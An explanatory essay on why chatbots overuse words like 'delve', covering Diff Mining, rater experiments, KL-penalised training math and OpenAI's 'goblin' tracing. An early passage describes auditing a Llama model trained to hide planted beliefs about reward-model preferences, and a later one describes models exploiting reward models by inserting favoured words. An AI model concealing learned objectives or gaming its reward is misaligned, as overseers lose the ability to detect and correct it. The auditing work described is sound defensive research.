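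At any one position, this difference ranks tokens in the same order as the ratio of their probabilities under the two models. The twentyfold rise from 0.05% to 1% therefore scores higher than the fivefold rise from 10% to 50%, although its JS divergence is far smaller. Diff Mining can detect words that are becoming more likely but are still too rare to appear in a modest sample of text.

The method runs both models on ordinary text, which can be unrelated to the fine-tuning. Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions. At every position they take the 100 tokens with the largest logit increases. They then count how often each token is among them and return the tokens with the highest counts. Counting helps exclude rare tokens that have a large ratio at one position by accident, because they are unlikely to have one at thousands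 of positions.

The first test of Diff Mining used small Qwen models trained on false facts about baking cakes. Some were trained on a mixture with up to twice as much ordinary text as baking text, which makes the subject harder to detect. At every mixture, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than Activation Difference Lens, an earlier technique that compares the models' internal activations. GPT-5, when asked to identify the subject, also did better with Diff Mining's list of tokens. A language model judged both the tokens' relevance and GPT-5's answers, so the scores include some judging error.

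A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and had then been trained to hide them. One belief was that reward models like recipes to contain chocolate. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 12.5% of positions in unrelated web text. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. Other reference texts revealed other beliefs. On multilingual text, the boosted tokens included colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish responses, and on school mathematics problems they included "odds".

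Matching tokens to beliefs is much easier for someone who already has the list of beliefs. "JavaScript" ranked high because of a supposed penalty for semicolons, but the word alone doesn't suggest semicolons. An investigator without the list would have to test the model's behaviour on JavaScript to find the connection.

Several results are closer to the word habits that concern users. For a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". For a model trained on both cake baking and computer code, a second version of the method sorted the boosted tokens into groups that tend to rise together. One group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, an unintended effect that Kocher and colleagues trace to the headings in the training documents. For a model trained to avoid saying "smile", the list included "selfies" but also many tokens that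 begin with a dash, such as "—you" and "—it". The dashes have no obvious connection with smiling and may come from the style of the training text.

Kocher and colleagues mostly test on planted subjects or personalities, and do not test on a word habit left by an ordinary RLHF or RLVR stage. Their method also outputs a list of single tokens, so the list may not show a word that the tokenizer splits into two common pieces. A phrase or a sentence pattern such as "not X, but Y" would at best appear as a rise in "not".

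## Does preference training cause the overused words?

Preference training probably contributes to some overused words, but the published evidence doesn't show how much. Finished assistants use many words more often than their base models do. Most studies compare only these two models, so they can't separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT. The few studies that test the checkpoints in between find that some habits appear mainly at SFT and others mainly at DPO.

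### Rival explanations

A word can become overused in several ways, and each predicts something different.

| Possible source | How it could cause overuse | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model learned the word from text where it was common | The base model already overuses it on the same prompts |
| SFT examples | The example responses often contain the word | Its rate jumps between the base and SFT checkpoints |
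| Text from other models | Pretraining text or SFT examples include chatbot output | The habit disappears when developers replace that text with human writing |
| Chat formatting | The markers around each turn prompt an assistant's style | The rate drops when the same model runs without the markers |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions set a certain tone | The rate drops when researchers leave the instructions out |
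| Preference training | Raters or a reward model favour responses with the word | Its rate jumps after the SFT checkpoint, and by less if the preference data no longer favour it |

These sources can combine. Suppose one company's raters like "delve" and its model learns to use the word constantly. If another company uses that model's responses as SFT examples, the new model will pick up "delve" before any preference training of its own, but raters' preferences would still be the original cause. This could easily happen in practice. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes adding synthetic examples to existing instruction datasets for SFT.

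Different models can favour the same word even without a system prompt. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word" with no system prompt, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

That result also counts against the simplest version of the pretraining explanation, in which models repeat whatever is common in their training text. "Serendipity" ranked only 113th among the 122 different answers by frequency in ordinary text. But a base model could still have learned that people say "serendipity" when asked for a word. The pretraining explanation therefore depends on how common a word is in similar contexts, which is much harder to measure than its overall frequency.

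### Juzek and Ward's first study

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tried to narrow down why GPT-3.5 overuses 21 words. All 21 had spiked in PubMed abstracts since 2020, and GPT-3.5 used them more than human authors did. It also used them far more often than preprint abstracts, news text and Wikipedia do, which makes ordinary training text an unlikely explanation. Because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, Juzek and Ward could only check the kinds of text it probably contains.

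They also tested a popular theory that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word was supposedly more common. The 21 words were not especially common in any of the national varieties of English they checked. However, most of the samples had only about a million words, which is too few to reliably measure the frequency of a word as rare as "delve".

Next, they compared Llama 2 Base with Llama 2 Chat by per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. For Base, entropy was 1.616 on human abstracts and 1.633 on GPT-3.5's rewrites, so the two were about equally predictable. For Chat, it was 1.051 and 0.886, so the rewrites were noticeably more predictable. This points to something in fine-tuning, though not to a particular stage. The rewrites also differed from the human abstracts in many ways besides the 21 words.

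Finally, 201 recruits in India compared abstracts with and without the words. They slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference across the 607 usable ratings was not significant. When one version used "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate the word with chatbots. They also blame their method, which forced GPT-3.5 to include words such as "surpasses" whether or not they suited the abstract.

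*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which studies models' habit of correcting a statement nobody made, cites these tentative results to support calling RLHF "probably the decisive" source of this habit. The paper acknowledges that this extends a finding about words to a sentence pattern, and that it did not measure any base models.

### The 2025 rater experiment

Juzek and Ward ran a larger experiment the next year, using the words that Llama 3.2 3B Instruct uses more often than Llama 3.2 3B Base. They gave each word an LHF-Score (for "learning from human feedback"), which is the percentage increase in its frequency divided by 1,000. "Nuanced" scores about 8.3, "revolutionize" 1.16 and "of" 0.002. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores.

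This time they reduced each of 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set, without forcing any words into the text. They dropped abstracts outside 90 to 110 words and those containing any of the 21 notorious words, because participants might recognise them. From the remaining 8,710, they took the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs of similar length with the largest differences in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

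AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries there where English is official or widely used. About 90% were from Africa. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs and chose the version they preferred overall. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 participants, or 46.8%: 158 who failed the attention checks, 18 who answered too fast and 11 who completed too few items. That left 4,039 ratings.

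Of the two versions, participants chose the one with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, a statistically significant preference (χ² = 9.4). Juzek and Ward concluded that raters systematically prefer these words and that human feedback is at least partly responsible for their overuse.

The result reversed when the word-heavy version contained "nuanced". Participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. These percentages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. The reversal is awkward for the theory, because "nuanced" had the largest increase of any word in the Llama comparison. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out to participants, as "delve" may have done earlier. If so, people who rated responses before these words became notorious could have reacted differently. But Juzek and Ward hadn't planned to analyse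 "nuanced" separately, so the reversal needs to be tested in a new study.

It also exposes a weakness in the LHF-Score. One use of "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average difference of 5.5 between the two versions. For those pairs, the score mostly reflects that one word, whose own score depends on a single use by the Base model.

### How certain is the preference?

The chi-square test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from only 213 people and 30 pairs of abstracts. If the abstract with more of the overused words happened to be clearer than the other one in its pair, many of the roughly 135 people who rated it would prefer it for that reason. The test would count each of their choices as separate evidence that people like the words.

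Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between people and between pairs. It estimated the probability of choosing the word-heavy version at 0.524, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The z-score of 33.2 compares this estimate with zero, not with 0.5, so it shows only that participants sometimes chose the word-heavy version.

The published figures are enough to run the right comparison, although Juzek and Ward don't report it. The standard error is 0.524/33.2, or about 0.0158, so:

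z = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5

This gives a p-value of about 0.13, which is not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55.5%, so the data are compatible with a modest preference for the words or with none.

Even a z-score of 1.5 may be too high. The model's estimated variance between participants is 0.104. If that estimate is right, this variance alone implies a standard error of about 0.022 for 213 participants, and a z-score of about 1.1.

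A repeat of the experiment needs more pairs, because recruiting more people to rate the same ones wouldn't fix the problem. The reported variance between pairs is 0.006, so with 30 pairs the standard error can't fall below about 0.014, however many people take part. A preference of 52.4% would then have a z-score of at most 1.7.

Even a clear preference would not prove that training caused the shift, because the experiment didn't involve training a model. Juzek and Ward's argument also relies on ruling out SFT. They wrote that instruction tuning was not known to cause overused words, but few researchers had tested the training stages separately at the time.

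### A study that found no significant effect

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concluded the opposite, that alignment training does not cause the "AI voice". Mahapatra generated 1,000 texts from each model, using 15 essay prompts on subjects such as remote work and climate change. The analysis counted 24 features chosen in advance, including headings, bullet points, semicolons, "delve into" and "in conclusion".

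For each feature, Mahapatra divided the model's rate by the rate in a sample of training text. For most models the sample came from the Pile, a large public text collection, and for the OLMo models it came from Dolma, the collection used to train them. The table gives the average of these ratios for four pairs of models.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
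| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |

Three of the four averages rose substantially. The high p-values mean that the test couldn't distinguish these changes from chance, but they don't show that nothing changed.

The test was unlikely to detect a change in so few features when one or two of them dominate the average. If it was a paired t-test, it divided the average change by its standard error. When one of 24 ratios rises and the other 23 stay the same, t is exactly 1 and the p-value is about 0.33, however much that ratio rises.

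OLMo 2 is close to this case. Its Instruct version used headings at 2,097 times the baseline rate, which accounts for over 80% of the average of 104.6. The ratio is so large because headings were almost absent from the baseline, a sample of Dolma. They were about 800 times as common in the Pile sample, so the same output would have a ratio of about 2.6 against that sample.

The one apparent fall also depends on a single phrase, "delve into", which Llama 3.1 8B Base used at 178 times the baseline rate. The published figures imply that, without this phrase, the average rose from about 5 in Base to at least 7 in Instruct.

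The pairs also have problems. The Mistral comparison uses version 0.3 of the base model but version 0.2 of Instruct. Mahapatra describes only the two Llama Instruct models as having had RLHF, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* includes preference tuning in the recipe for OLMo 2 Instruct too. None of these comparisons separates the effect of preference training from that of SFT.

In the study, the base Llama 3.1 model overused "delve into", which it can't have learned from its own preference training. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so its pretraining text may have included chatbot output. A much smaller model that Mahapatra trained on the Pile, which predates ChatGPT, never used the phrase in the same test. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it fits the idea that new models learn overused words from the output of older ones.

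### Why the two studies disagree

Juzek and Ward tested Llama 3.2 3B, as did Mahapatra, and in both studies the Instruct version used the typical features of chatbot prose more than the Base version did. The two studies disagree mainly because they analysed the results differently.

Juzek and Ward counted every word, while Mahapatra used a fixed list of 24 features that did not include "nuanced" or "underscore". Several of the listed features, such as semicolons, were much rarer in the models' output than in the baseline text. Averaging these with headings and stock phrases can hide a large rise in a few words.

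The baselines also differ. Juzek and Ward compared Instruct directly with Base, while Mahapatra compared each model with the Pile. A phrase that is extremely rare in the Pile can therefore dominate both models' averages in Mahapatra's comparison.

Finally, the two studies count different things as observations. Juzek and Ward tested each word separately and treated every use as an observation. Mahapatra's comparison has only 24 observations per model, one for each feature, so generating more essays would barely change the p-value. Juzek and Ward's test can therefore detect a change in a single word, while Mahapatra's can detect only a fairly consistent change across the 24 features.

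Mahapatra attributes the high ratios to context shift. Models mostly write explanations and essays, which contain more headings, lists and formal phrases than the average text in the Pile. This is a good reason to expect high ratios even in a base model, but it doesn't explain why three of the four Instruct models had even higher ratios on the same prompts.

### Other comparisons of base and tuned models

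Reinhart and colleagues examined grammar as well as words in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (PNAS, 2025). They gave models 500 words of human writing, asked for 500 more and measured 66 linguistic features. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises their method and results.

Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaving the door open", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalizations (nouns formed from other words, such as "examination") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did, so the shift affects both grammar and word choice. Llama base models were closer to human writing than the tuned versions.

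*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that base models came closest to human style. One of the best was davinci-002, an old OpenAI model and, according to the study, the last one it tested whose training data contained no text from earlier models. The best overall was the base version of Llama 3.1, a newer model, so some chatbot text in pretraining evidently doesn't prevent a base model from matching human style when it continues human writing. The same model family overused "delve into" in Mahapatra's test, but there the prompt was an instruction to write an essay.

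Comparing different generations of models makes it even harder to find the cause. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found less varied vocabulary and grammar in instruction-tuned models from 2024 or earlier than in base models from before 2023. The two groups differ in pretraining data as well as tuning.

### What happens at each training stage

Checkpoints from open models come closest to isolating the effect of a single training stage. In the Tülu 3 family, Peng and colleagues found that the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y" increased by 0.019 uses per 10,000 characters at SFT and by 0.154 at DPO. In OLMo 2, it increased by 0.077 at SFT and by 0.124 at DPO. The larger increases at DPO are the strongest evidence so far that preference training can increase a particular habit. The SFT result for OLMo 2 is less certain, because excluding answers that hit the length limit turns the increase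 into a decrease.

If DPO caused the increase directly, the preferred responses in the training data should contain the construction more often than the rejected ones. Peng and colleagues found little difference after adjusting for length and the share of Chinese characters, with odds ratios of 0.95 for Tülu 3 and 1.04 for OLMo 2, where 1 means no difference. Before adjustment, the construction was 14.7% more common in the preferred responses for Tülu 3 and 26.5% more common for OLMo 2, but few responses contained it at all. In the Tülu 3 data, it appeared in 86 preferred and 75 rejected responses out of about 272,000 pairs. DPO may have increased the construction indirectly, for example by favouring a style of answer that tends to include it.

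The open models also don't show the overuse found in commercial ones. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in human text. Whatever made it so common in commercial models may be missing from the open models' training recipes.

Other habits seem to form before preference training. Parikh tested checkpoints from three open training pipelines with 96 requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a tree." SFT caused the largest shift towards the answers that most models give, and later stages changed little. As noted earlier, Tülu 3 used "rather than" no more after DPO or RLVR than after SFT, so that phrase also shows no sign of an effect from preference training.

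The effect of a training stage can also depend on the data that came before it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows three training routes that start from the same OLMo 3 base model, and measures how much 16 responses to the same prompt differ in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

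| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The Think route used SFT examples from only two teacher models, and most of the loss of diversity happened during SFT. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint but used more varied examples, which restored some of the diversity and left more for DPO to remove. Judging from the Think results alone, DPO would seem to have little effect. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and kept nearly all their diversity, so reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model's output.

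These figures describe variety, not the overuse of particular words. Karouzos and colleagues found that a measure of varied wording stayed stable or rose while differences in meaning shrank. Their results can't show when "nuanced" became common, but they do show why the answer might differ between two models trained in the same sequence of stages.

A controlled experiment could test whether preference training causes a particular habit. Peng and colleagues propose starting several training runs from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same prompts and amount of training, and changing only whether the preference pairs favour the habit. For "nuanced", researchers could take pairs whose preferred response contains the word and, for half of the runs, replace it with a suitable synonym. If use of the word rose less in those runs, the preference data would be a cause. If it rose equally in both groups,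 the direct preference for the word would not explain the increase.

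## Why does a slight preference become a large change in frequency?

Juzek and Ward suspect that raters' preference for certain words is so slight that it escaped notice, and that training then amplifies it. Training balances reward against the KL penalty, so a model doesn't simply use a word as often as raters choose it. When the penalty is weak, a tiny difference in reward can greatly change the word's frequency, which is how a preference of only 52.4% could make a word dozens of times as common.

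### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability of writing it, and R(y) its reward. KL-penalised training tries to maximise

J(π) = average of [R(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

The average runs over the model's own responses. To find the maximum, multiply each response's reference probability by exp(R(y)/β), then divide by the sum of all these products, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one:

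π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to compare two responses, a and b. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

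π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp([R(a) − R(b)] / β)

Suppose a reward model adds a bonus δ to every response that contains a certain word. If responses with and without the word otherwise earn the same rewards, the optimum multiplies the odds of the word appearing (the share of responses with it divided by the share without it) by exp(δ/β). If responses with the word also tend to be more accurate, the word's frequency will rise for that reason too.

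DPO is designed to reach the same optimum without a reward model. The formula for π* implies that R(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in any comparison of two responses. DPO therefore treats β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the reward and adjusts the language model until the differences in this reward between responses fit the preference data.

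### An example with numbers

The Bradley–Terry model, which DPO and most reward models use, turns preference rates into reward gaps. If raters choose one response over another with probability p, the gap is

δ = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A 52.4% preference gives δ = ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. Since exp(0.096) is about 1.10, the odds multiplier exp(δ/β) is about 1.10 raised to the power 1/β. That power is 20 at β = 0.05 and 50 at β = 0.02, so the odds grow as much as money earning 10% compound interest for 20 or 50 years. The table applies this multiplier to a word that the reference model uses in 1% of its responses.

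| β | Odds multiplier | Share of responses with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 55% |
| 0.01 | about 14,900 | 99.3% |

Developers use values in this range. *From Lists to Emojis* used 0.1 for DPO and started at 0.01 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for ordinary DPO and chose 0.01.

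The word appears in half of all responses when β equals δ/ln 99, or about 0.021. Near that value, a small change in β greatly changes the word's frequency, so two developers with the same preference data but slightly different values of β could end up with models that use the word at very different rates.

The table is an illustration, not an estimate for any real word. The 52.4% comes from Juzek and Ward's experiment. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 55.5%, so raters may have no preference at all. At β = 0.05, the word would appear in 0.45% of responses at the low end of that interval and 46% at the high end. The experiment measured preference for abstracts with many overused words, so the preference for a single word is probably weaker.

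The example also assumes that the reward model learns the gap exactly, gives the same bonus for every prompt, and applies it once per response. It assumes that training reaches the optimum and that rewards stay on the Bradley–Terry scale. The scale matters because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. DPO uses that scale by construction, but reinforcement learning code often rescales rewards, so one can't compare the β values of two such runs without knowing how each one rescaled its rewards.

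### Why a word might earn a bonus

Raters may skim, and Juzek and Ward allowed for this by discarding a rating only if it took less than 40% of the estimated minimum reading time. They set that minimum at 225 milliseconds plus 25 milliseconds per character, or about 35 seconds for two abstracts totalling 1,400 characters, so they would have kept a choice made after 15 seconds. Nobody can check the reasoning of two abstracts in that time, but a word such as "underscore" is easy to spot and may make the text seem more expert.

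A reward model can also favor a word that no rater likes. If careful responses contain "nuanced" more often than careless ones, raters may choose them for their care, and the reward model may learn to reward the word. The language model can then raise its score by adding "nuanced", which is much easier than writing carefully. *From Lists to Emojis* makes this argument about formatting, which a model can change more easily than the quality of its content.

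A reward model can learn to favour lists from very little data. In 2024, *From Lists to Emojis* added about 100 list-favouring pairs (0.14%) to a set of 71,600 preference pairs. The reward model then favoured the list in 71.5% of test pairs, up from 51%. Adding ten times as many pairs raised this only to 79.5%. Bold type needed more examples. Adding 0.14% raised its share from 57.5% to 61%, and adding 0.70% raised it to 88%. The added pairs isolated one feature and always favoured it, so a reward model might need many more pairs to learn to favour a word from ordinary, mixed data.

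### Familiar text

Later work suggests that raters favour more than particular words or formats. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer typical text in general. They cite psychological research which found that people tend to like things they have seen before, and that they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to read. They call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias and write the reward as

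R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here R_true is the response's real usefulness, π_ref is a base model's probability for it, and α is the strength of the bias.

To test whether α is above zero, *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. It took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then calculated each response's probability under two base models. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in probability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

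A second test used five smaller base models and four preference datasets, at least one labelled by GPT-4. The base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the test did not match the responses for correctness, and better answers may simply be more probable.

Substituting the biased reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β)

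The exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, so among equally useful responses, probability shifts toward those that were already more probable. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so a response that starts out twice as probable as an equally useful alternative would end up about 104 times as probable.

That number is probably far too high. The test estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is 200 times as large for a 200-token text. For two responses of that length, the exponent would be 1 + 0.57/(200 × 0.1), or about 1.03, and the factor of two would hardly change. Even at β = 0.01, the exponent would be only about 1.3. There is good evidence that the bias exists, but much weaker evidence that it alone causes a severe loss of variety.

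Typicality bias also doesn't easily explain the rise of "delve". In the earlier example, a base model gives "explore", "examine" and "delve" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. An exponent of 2 changes these to 78%, 20% and 2%, so "delve" becomes rarer. A general preference for the familiar can explain why a model keeps telling the same joke, but a word that is rare in the base model would need some other source of reward to become common.

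### Which words differ between preferred and rejected responses

Saini and colleagues examined where preference data could supply that reward. In 4,000 pairs of responses, they first identified the token types that each made up more than 0.2% of the text. Only 50 to 53 types did, depending on the tokenizer, but they accounted for 36% to 41% of the tokens in separate test responses. Most were function words, punctuation, digits and formatting marks, such as "the", the comma and the asterisks used for bold type.

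They then used another 4,000 pairs to measure whether each type was more common in preferred or rejected responses, and checked whether the difference had the same direction in 1,961 new pairs. A positive score means that the direction tended to be the same.

| Tokenizer | Frequent types | All other types |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.00033 | 0.00123 |
| Llama 3 | 0.00032 | 0.00160 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00029 | 0.00156 |

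The less frequent types had the more repeatable association, with a confidence interval for the difference above zero for all three tokenizers. The scores look tiny partly because each is the product of two small differences. If a token's rate in preferred responses is 52% of its combined rate in preferred and rejected responses, in both sets of pairs, it contributes a score of 0.0016. So these associations are about as slight as the preference in the worked example.

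This makes it plausible that training changes content words more than "the" or "of", which is consistent with the word counts. However, the associations don't show that raters like unusual words. "Less frequent" here means any word outside the top 50 or so, including ordinary words such as "important". A word may also be more common in preferred responses because it is part of the correct answer.

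Saini and colleagues then masked the frequent types, which removes them from the DPO score but leaves them in the text that the model reads. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses, from 50.4% to 53.1%. Masking 50 random types gave 50.2%. But masking about 100 frequent types lowered the rate to 42.7%. In principle, masking frequent types could make overuse worse by concentrating training on the words that already differ most, but the win rate doesn't measure overuse.

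### The argument that collapse is built in

GX-Chen and colleagues argue from the formula for the optimum that, under common settings, even a perfectly trained model with good data and unlimited computing power would produce only a narrow range of outputs. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable, so the model would practically never produce the other.

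*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every response the reference model could write keeps a probability above zero. This doesn't contradict the finding that collapse can happen despite the penalty, because a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is also above zero. As *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the penalty only counteracts the pressure to collapse, so developers have to tune its strength.

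If two responses have the same reward, however, their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In RLVR, every correct answer typically earns one point, so the optimum does not favour "nuanced" over "subtle" if both appear equally often in correct answers.

Under RLVR, a word that goes with correct answers also becomes more frequent, but only up to a limit. Suppose solutions with "wait" are correct 60% of the time and those without it 40% of the time. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy produces only correct solutions, and the odds of "wait" rise by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A preference bonus δ multiplies the odds by exp(δ/β), which grows without limit as β shrinks. In theory, then, preference-based training should cause larger word shifts than RLVR.

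In practice, training can reduce variety more than the optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with one point for either number. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula predicts that both numbers would survive unless the starting model almost never wrote 2. Training probably went further because a more frequent answer is also reinforced more often, so an early lead grows. When the researchers adjusted the rewards to make the two numbers equally likely at the optimum, many runs kept both.

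They found much less narrowing on creative questions, where answers were scored by a reward model rather than checked against a right answer. After GRPO, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.41 to 0.50, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The number of clearly different answers per question stayed at about four.

Other measurements of finished models also vary. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same option in over 94% of calls. On some prompts the gap in logits exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that, after alignment, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, produced answers with only one meaning. That may be what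 the developer wanted for factual questions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the human data they should match, so collapse is common but does not happen in every model.

### Where the formula stops describing practice

Developers usually stop training before the model reaches the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* analyses idealised training in which the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a constant rate, so each update multiplies the odds by the same factor. If a run at β = 0.02 stops halfway to the optimum on this logarithmic scale, it multiplies the word's odds by about 11 instead of 122, and the word reaches 10% of responses instead of 55%. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a larger β.

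Clipping slows the change further. PPO and GRPO limit how much they reward a change in a token's probability in a single update, often to about 20%. At that limit, a twentyfold rise takes at least 17 updates. The limit matters most for rare words, since a 20% rise adds only 0.01 percentage points to a probability of 0.05%. Clipping mainly changes how fast a word's frequency rises, so a long enough run can still produce a large shift.

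The penalty used in training may differ from the one in the formula. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect penalise KL divergence with the two models swapped. The optimum then has a different form, and in the worked example the word would appear in about 49% of responses at β = 0.05 and 79% at β = 0.02. The exact figures in the earlier table therefore depend on which form of the penalty the software applies, a detail that few model reports would mention.

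Training amplifies a reward model's mistakes just as it amplifies real preferences. At β = 0.02, an error of 0.05 in a word's bonus multiplies the word's odds by about 12. In *From Lists to Emojis*, a reward model trained on data with all bold responses removed still favoured bold type in 57.5% of test pairs. DPO training on that reward model's choices increased a Llama model's use of bold type and lists, although the model already used both heavily.

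DPO can also change a word's rate in ways that the word's association with preferred responses would not predict. The DPO score depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can improve while both become less probable. Saini and colleagues cite several studies that observed this. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may not be in the data.

Repeated training rounds can make the shift much larger than the formula gives for a single round. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum at β = 0.05, then uses the result as the new reference model and trains again with the same reward. Each round multiplies the odds by 6.8, so a word that starts in 1% of responses reaches 6.5%, then 32%, then 76%. DeepSeek-AI's practice of replacing the reference model every 400 steps allows the shift to accumulate in this way, though its runs did not reach the optimum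 each time. Training new models on the output of old ones can also pass the increased use on to the new models.

New ratings could also reverse the process. Juzek and Ward found that raters preferred abstracts with "nuanced" 46.6% of the time. If a reward model learned that preference, one round at β = 0.05 would reduce a word's frequency from 1% of responses to about 0.07%.

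## How can an overused word be traced to the reward behind it?

OpenAI has published the most detailed account so far of how a developer traced an overused word to a reward. The word was "goblin", which ChatGPT had begun to use in metaphors. In one example from Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), ChatGPT called ovens "filthy little goblins".

### The goblin investigation

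In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

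Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one option, Nerdy, added a system prompt that described a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". It had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

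The prompt could explain part of this, since a model told to be playful may mention goblins without any special training. But the word had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give the outputs with these words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

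OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward did not directly explain why "goblin" also appeared in other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had risen from 1% of responses to 4%, the rate without it might have risen from 0.02% to about 0.08%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from Nerdy training to the model's other responses.

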